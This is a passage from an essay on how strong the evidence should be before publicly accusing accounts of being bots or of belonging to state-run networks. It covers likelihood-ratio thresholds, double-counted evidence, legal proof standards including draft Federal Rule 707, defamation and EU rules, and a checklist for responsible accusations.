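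| Public accusation against a named person | 19 times | 95% | 361 |
| Government sanction | 99 times | 99% | 1,881 |

Someone who thinks a false label does no more harm than a missed bot could use a threshold of 50%. The evidence would then need a ratio of 19, still more than twice what the Botometer flag provided. A sanction targets a person or company, so the evidence of who ran or paid for the accounts has to be this strong too, not just the evidence that software posted for them.

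The table leaves out bot counts and court findings. Publishing a bot count doesn't accuse any individual, so measured error rates and a range that reflects the uncertainty matter more than certainty about each account. Courts have their own standards of proof and must also hear the accused.

These thresholds don't limit the total number of mistakes. If an accuser names 10,000 accounts and is exactly 95% sure of each, it should expect about 500 of them to be genuine. The case for a higher threshold therefore gets stronger as the list gets longer.

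### Counting the same evidence twice

Accusers can appear to reach a ratio of 361 by combining weak signals. Three signals with a ratio of 8 each would give 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, if they were independent, but signals from the same posts usually aren't.

Courts have made the mistake of treating related evidence as independent. In 1964, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Janet and Malcolm Collins with robbery because the couple matched a description of the robbers. A mathematician multiplied assumed frequencies for six features, including a man with a beard (1 in 10) and a man with a moustache (1 in 4), and got odds of 1 in 12 million that a random couple would match. But men with beards often have moustaches too, so multiplying the two figures made the match seem rarer than it was. The frequencies also hadn't been obtained by a reliable method. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

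At Sally Clark's murder trial in Britain, a paediatrician testified that the chance of two babies in her family dying of sudden infant death syndrome was 1 in 73 million. She was convicted, but an appeal court later overturned the conviction. The paediatrician had squared the chance for one baby, 1 in 8,543, although genes or a shared environment could make a second death more likely. The figure was also misleading because two murders in one family are extremely rare too, so the two explanations needed to be compared. A coordination study leaves out the same comparison if it reports only how unlikely its pattern would be among independent users, without considering how rare coordination is.

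A retired man who reposts political news all day posts a lot, writes little of his own and rarely pauses for long, all because of the same habit. Suppose each of these signals appears in 80% of bots and 10% of people, a ratio of 8. Among accounts that post a lot, however, 90% of the bots and 60% of the people also write little of their own, so the ratio for this second signal is only 1.5. If 95% of the bots and 80% of the people with both traits also rarely pause, the ratio for the third is about 1.2.

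The signals' combined likelihood ratio is about 14. With a 5% base rate, the probability that the account is a bot is 43%. An accuser who treated the signals as independent would use a ratio of 512 and report 96%.

Two detectors trained on the same labels don't provide fully independent evidence, and neither do a detector and a language model that reads the posts the detector has already scored. Evidence from a separate source, such as a payment or login record, usually adds more than a second result of this kind.

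### Can someone be blamed for belonging to a flagged group?

In the earlier example of a 400-account check, 65% of the 4,000 flagged accounts were bots. Could the research firm call a particular account a bot on that basis? Philosophers of law have discussed similar cases for decades.

In one thought experiment, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid, and there are no tickets or witnesses to show who they were. Any spectator picked at random probably didn't pay, which is normally enough to win a civil case. Yet it seems wrong that the organisers could sue any spectator they liked and win. In another, a bus hits a colour-blind woman in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses. Most people don't think that this figure alone should make the company liable.

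Some philosophers think these intuitions are a bias, since courts rely on eyewitnesses, who are often wrong. This argument is somewhat persuasive for account lists, because human coders make mistakes too. But at most it would justify relying on the probability, and 65% is below every threshold in the table above.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kaye and Nance object that the evidence is suspiciously thin, because a fair investigation would normally have produced more. This objection is weak in the rodeo example, where there is nothing more to find, but much stronger for account lists, because an accuser can read the posts and write to the owner, and a platform can check the logins. A platform that names someone without taking these steps has chosen not to gather evidence that was available to it.

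Other philosophers point out that everyone belongs to many groups, and the probability depends on which group is used. Botometer's precision, for example, was much lower among German politicians than overall. A flagged German councillor belongs to both populations, so an accuser could quote whichever figure they preferred.

Another argument, which Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, attributes to Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, concerns incentives. If the organisers can sue any spectator, paying for a seat gives no protection, so the law no longer discourages people from sneaking in. Ross doubts that cases like the bus accident are common enough to affect how anyone behaves. But platforms run detectors on millions of accounts, and honesty doesn't protect a user who happens to post like a bot from suspension.

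The argument that best fits published lists comes from Alexander Nunn, whom Ross also discusses. Nunn thinks that if the same statistic could convict anyone in a group, and convicting everyone would certainly include an innocent person, then convicting even one of them on that statistic violates due process. Someone who publishes a list does accuse everyone on it at once. With a precision of 65%, the firm would know that about 1,400 of its 4,000 accusations were false. Taken strictly, though, Nunn's argument would forbid most long lists, even one of 1,000 accounts with 99% precision, because about ten of those accounts would be genuine.

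Ross thinks the objection can't simply be that the evidence is statistical. In his version of the bus case, the Blue company runs 75% of the buses. Tyre marks at the scene match 90% of its buses and 5% of its rival's, and a hubcap found there matches 96% and 2%. He assumes no known correlation between the tyres and the hubcaps. The ratios are 18 and 48, which raise the odds that the bus was Blue's from 3 to 1 to about 2,600 to 1. The evidence is still all statistical, but it is hard to accept that the victim should get nothing. Ross argues that the leading theories don't easily explain why adding more statistics makes such a difference.

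Some American appeal courts have also upheld convictions based only on a match in a DNA database. Ross gives an example in which the chance of a coincidental match is one in ten million, whereas Botometer flagged about one person in 40 at a threshold of 0.76.

An accuser shouldn't name a person just because most accounts on the same list are fake. The accuser should have evidence about that person's account from a source other than the detector, and should have looked for an innocent explanation. A platform can reasonably take small, reversible steps based only on the detector's flag, such as asking the owner to pass a verification check. The result is evidence about that account, although a failed check proves little if the owner has stopped using it.

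### What courts and regulators already require

Judges have long had to decide whether to trust technical methods they can't assess themselves. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested asking whether anyone can test a method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use and whether specialists generally accept it. Botometer would have done well on review and acceptance, since hundreds of studies used it, but badly on standards, because researchers had no agreed threshold for labeling an account a bot.

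Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side presenting an expert to show that it is more likely than not that the expert reliably applied reliable methods to the facts of the case. A detector that works on American politicians could fail this test in a case about German ones.

Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover software output that a party presents without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a face-recognition result presented by a witness who only pressed the button. A draft Rule 707, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's tests to such "machine-generated evidence", but not to the output of basic scientific instruments. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence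 Challenges the Federal Rules*.

Commenters disagreed about whether courts needed the rule yet, and many thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some critics feared the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

In May 2026 the committee produced a redraft that covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. Furman's report includes a draft note for judges. It recommends considering:

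- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to it
- whether the opposing side has enough information about how and why it works

These questions would be just as useful outside court. Botometer does fairly well on independent access, which let outsiders discover its errors, but badly on training data. X's announcement about its 200,000 accounts doesn't provide enough information to answer any of the questions. The note also says that judges should usually reject a system nobody can explain, unless validation studies or similar evidence show a low error rate. That seems right for language models, because their explanations may not reflect how they reached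 their verdicts. But the note doesn't define a low error rate, and a rate that is low enough when bots are common may be far too high when they are rare.

The committee decided not to seek new public comments on the redraft yet, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is going ahead with its own rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have a text in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

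Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would govern only what evidence a federal court may consider, and evidence that meets that standard can still be too weak to decide a case. The rule also wouldn't apply to most accusations about fake accounts, because they never reach a court.

Defamation law applies more directly to public accusations. In the United States, public officials and public figures who sue must prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Private individuals usually need to prove only carelessness. In England, a publisher who defends an accusation as true must prove that it is.

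English courts also distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. The publisher has to justify the level its words convey, so a graded standard already exists. But defamation law mainly protects people whom readers can identify. It did not help the users on Hamilton 68's secret list, and a person who posts under a false name for safety may have to reveal their real name to sue. Politicians also cannot be sued for what they say in parliament.

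Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that suspends an account or restricts its posts must generally tell the owner which facts and rule it relied on, and whether it used automated means. The owner has at least six months to complain, and the platform can't leave the decision to software alone. The owner can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Platforms don't have to give reasons for removing deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers a lot of spam.

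If X wrongly suspends an EU user, the user should learn the reason under these rules, but X wouldn't have to say that it had also counted the account as part of a Chinese bot farm. The appeal rules don't cover accusations by governments, universities or private firms that have no power over the account.

Outside investigators can use the Berkeley Protocol, a guide to investigating human rights abuses and international crimes with online material. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office published it in 2020. It advises investigators to consider several hypotheses, collect no more personal data than they need, and save each page with its address, the time of capture and a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. These practices would help in cases like X's, where the posts disappear when the platform suspends the accounts. The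 protocol sets no minimum probability that a conclusion must meet before publication.

### Should people ignore claims without account lists?

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that claims about the prevalence or influence of social bots "should be ignored" unless they come with lists of account IDs. They believe "a prevailing culture of intransparency" let flawed methods spread through a whole field.

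Readers can usually ignore a bot percentage published without a list of accounts, error rates or an independent check, because they have no way to correct for its mistakes. With a list, a critic can discover that the supposed bots include a paediatrician and a local party branch. Ignoring the percentage doesn't mean concluding that there were no bots.

The same rule would be too strict for attribution. Meta blamed two Russian companies for Doppelgänger nearly two years before the FBI affidavit named the same ones, but it didn't show outsiders its internal records. Its accusation was very probably correct, yet anyone following the rule would have ignored it for lack of data.

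Readers can treat an unsupported accusation as testimony and ask how much more likely the accuser would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. The answer depends on the accuser's record and interests, and on whether anyone independent has seen the evidence. Hardly anyone has measured how often accusers are right, so most such accusations should change a reader's mind only modestly.

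Investigators who oppose full disclosure worry that it could help operators hide or expose innocent people, as the Benalla spreadsheets did. Neither concern justifies withholding error rates. Reporting that coders confirmed 130 of 200 flagged accounts identifies nobody and tells operators very little. Gallwitz and Kreil's rule would be better if it accepted a confidential, independent inspection instead of a public list.

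Others fear that strict standards protect covert campaigns, since an operator only has to leave enough doubt to avoid being named. A higher threshold does let more operations escape public blame. But a platform can remove a network without naming its sponsor, as Facebook did in July 2018. An outside investigator can also report that accounts hid who ran them and posted the same text, while saying that the sponsor is unknown. A strict standard therefore delays only the sponsor's name, though voters may want that name before an election. Accusers can still publish a suspicion if they label it as one and explain what evidence is missing.

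False accusations can also help operators. Once a newspaper has called a real person a bot, propagandists can cite the mistake whenever someone exposes a genuine network.

Critics call numerical thresholds arbitrary because nothing important changes between 94% and 95%. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* argues that almost any way of thinking about proof has sharp cut-offs, and that a probabilistic approach only makes them explicit. A more serious problem is that accusers rarely know the base rate or the likelihood ratio. They can still try a range of plausible values, and they should tell readers if the accusation passes the threshold only if one assumes that half the accounts in a discussion are bots.

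Careful grading also fails if headlines drop the word "suspected", as they did with X's announcement. Accusers can't fully control this, but they can state the main uncertainty in the sentence journalists are most likely to quote, which Hamilton 68's opening summary did not do.

### What a responsible accusation should contain

A bot count that names nobody can leave out the items about sponsors and objections. An accusation against a named person, company or state should include everything in this table:

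| What the accuser should provide | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| A separate conclusion on automation, hidden identity, coordination, control and effect | Treating evidence of coordination as proof of foreign control |
| The dates, platforms and number of accounts, and how the accuser chose them | Judging a whole network by its most striking posts |
| The detector, its version and threshold, and results at other thresholds | A finding that depends on one arbitrary setting |
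| Error rates from a blind check of accounts in the same discussion | A detector that works on its training data but flags these users |
| The same measurements for ordinary accounts | Mistaking fans or very active users for a network |
| The source of each piece of evidence, and which pieces depend on each other | Counting one signal or one company's records several times |
| Other possible operators, and the evidence against them | Blaming a state for the work of a contractor, a volunteer or an imitator |
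| A confidence level for each conclusion, with the scale defined | Reading "moderate confidence" as either proof or a coin toss |
| The account list, or an independent inspector's findings | Genuine users among the accused |
| A way to object, and dated corrections | Mistakes that only the account's owner can reveal |
| Who paid for the analysis and who benefits from it | Methods or settings chosen to please a client |

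The blind check probably takes the most work for an accuser that already has the data. At five minutes an account, each coder would need about 33 hours to check 400 accounts. A platform, a government or a firm that sells bot estimates can manage that.
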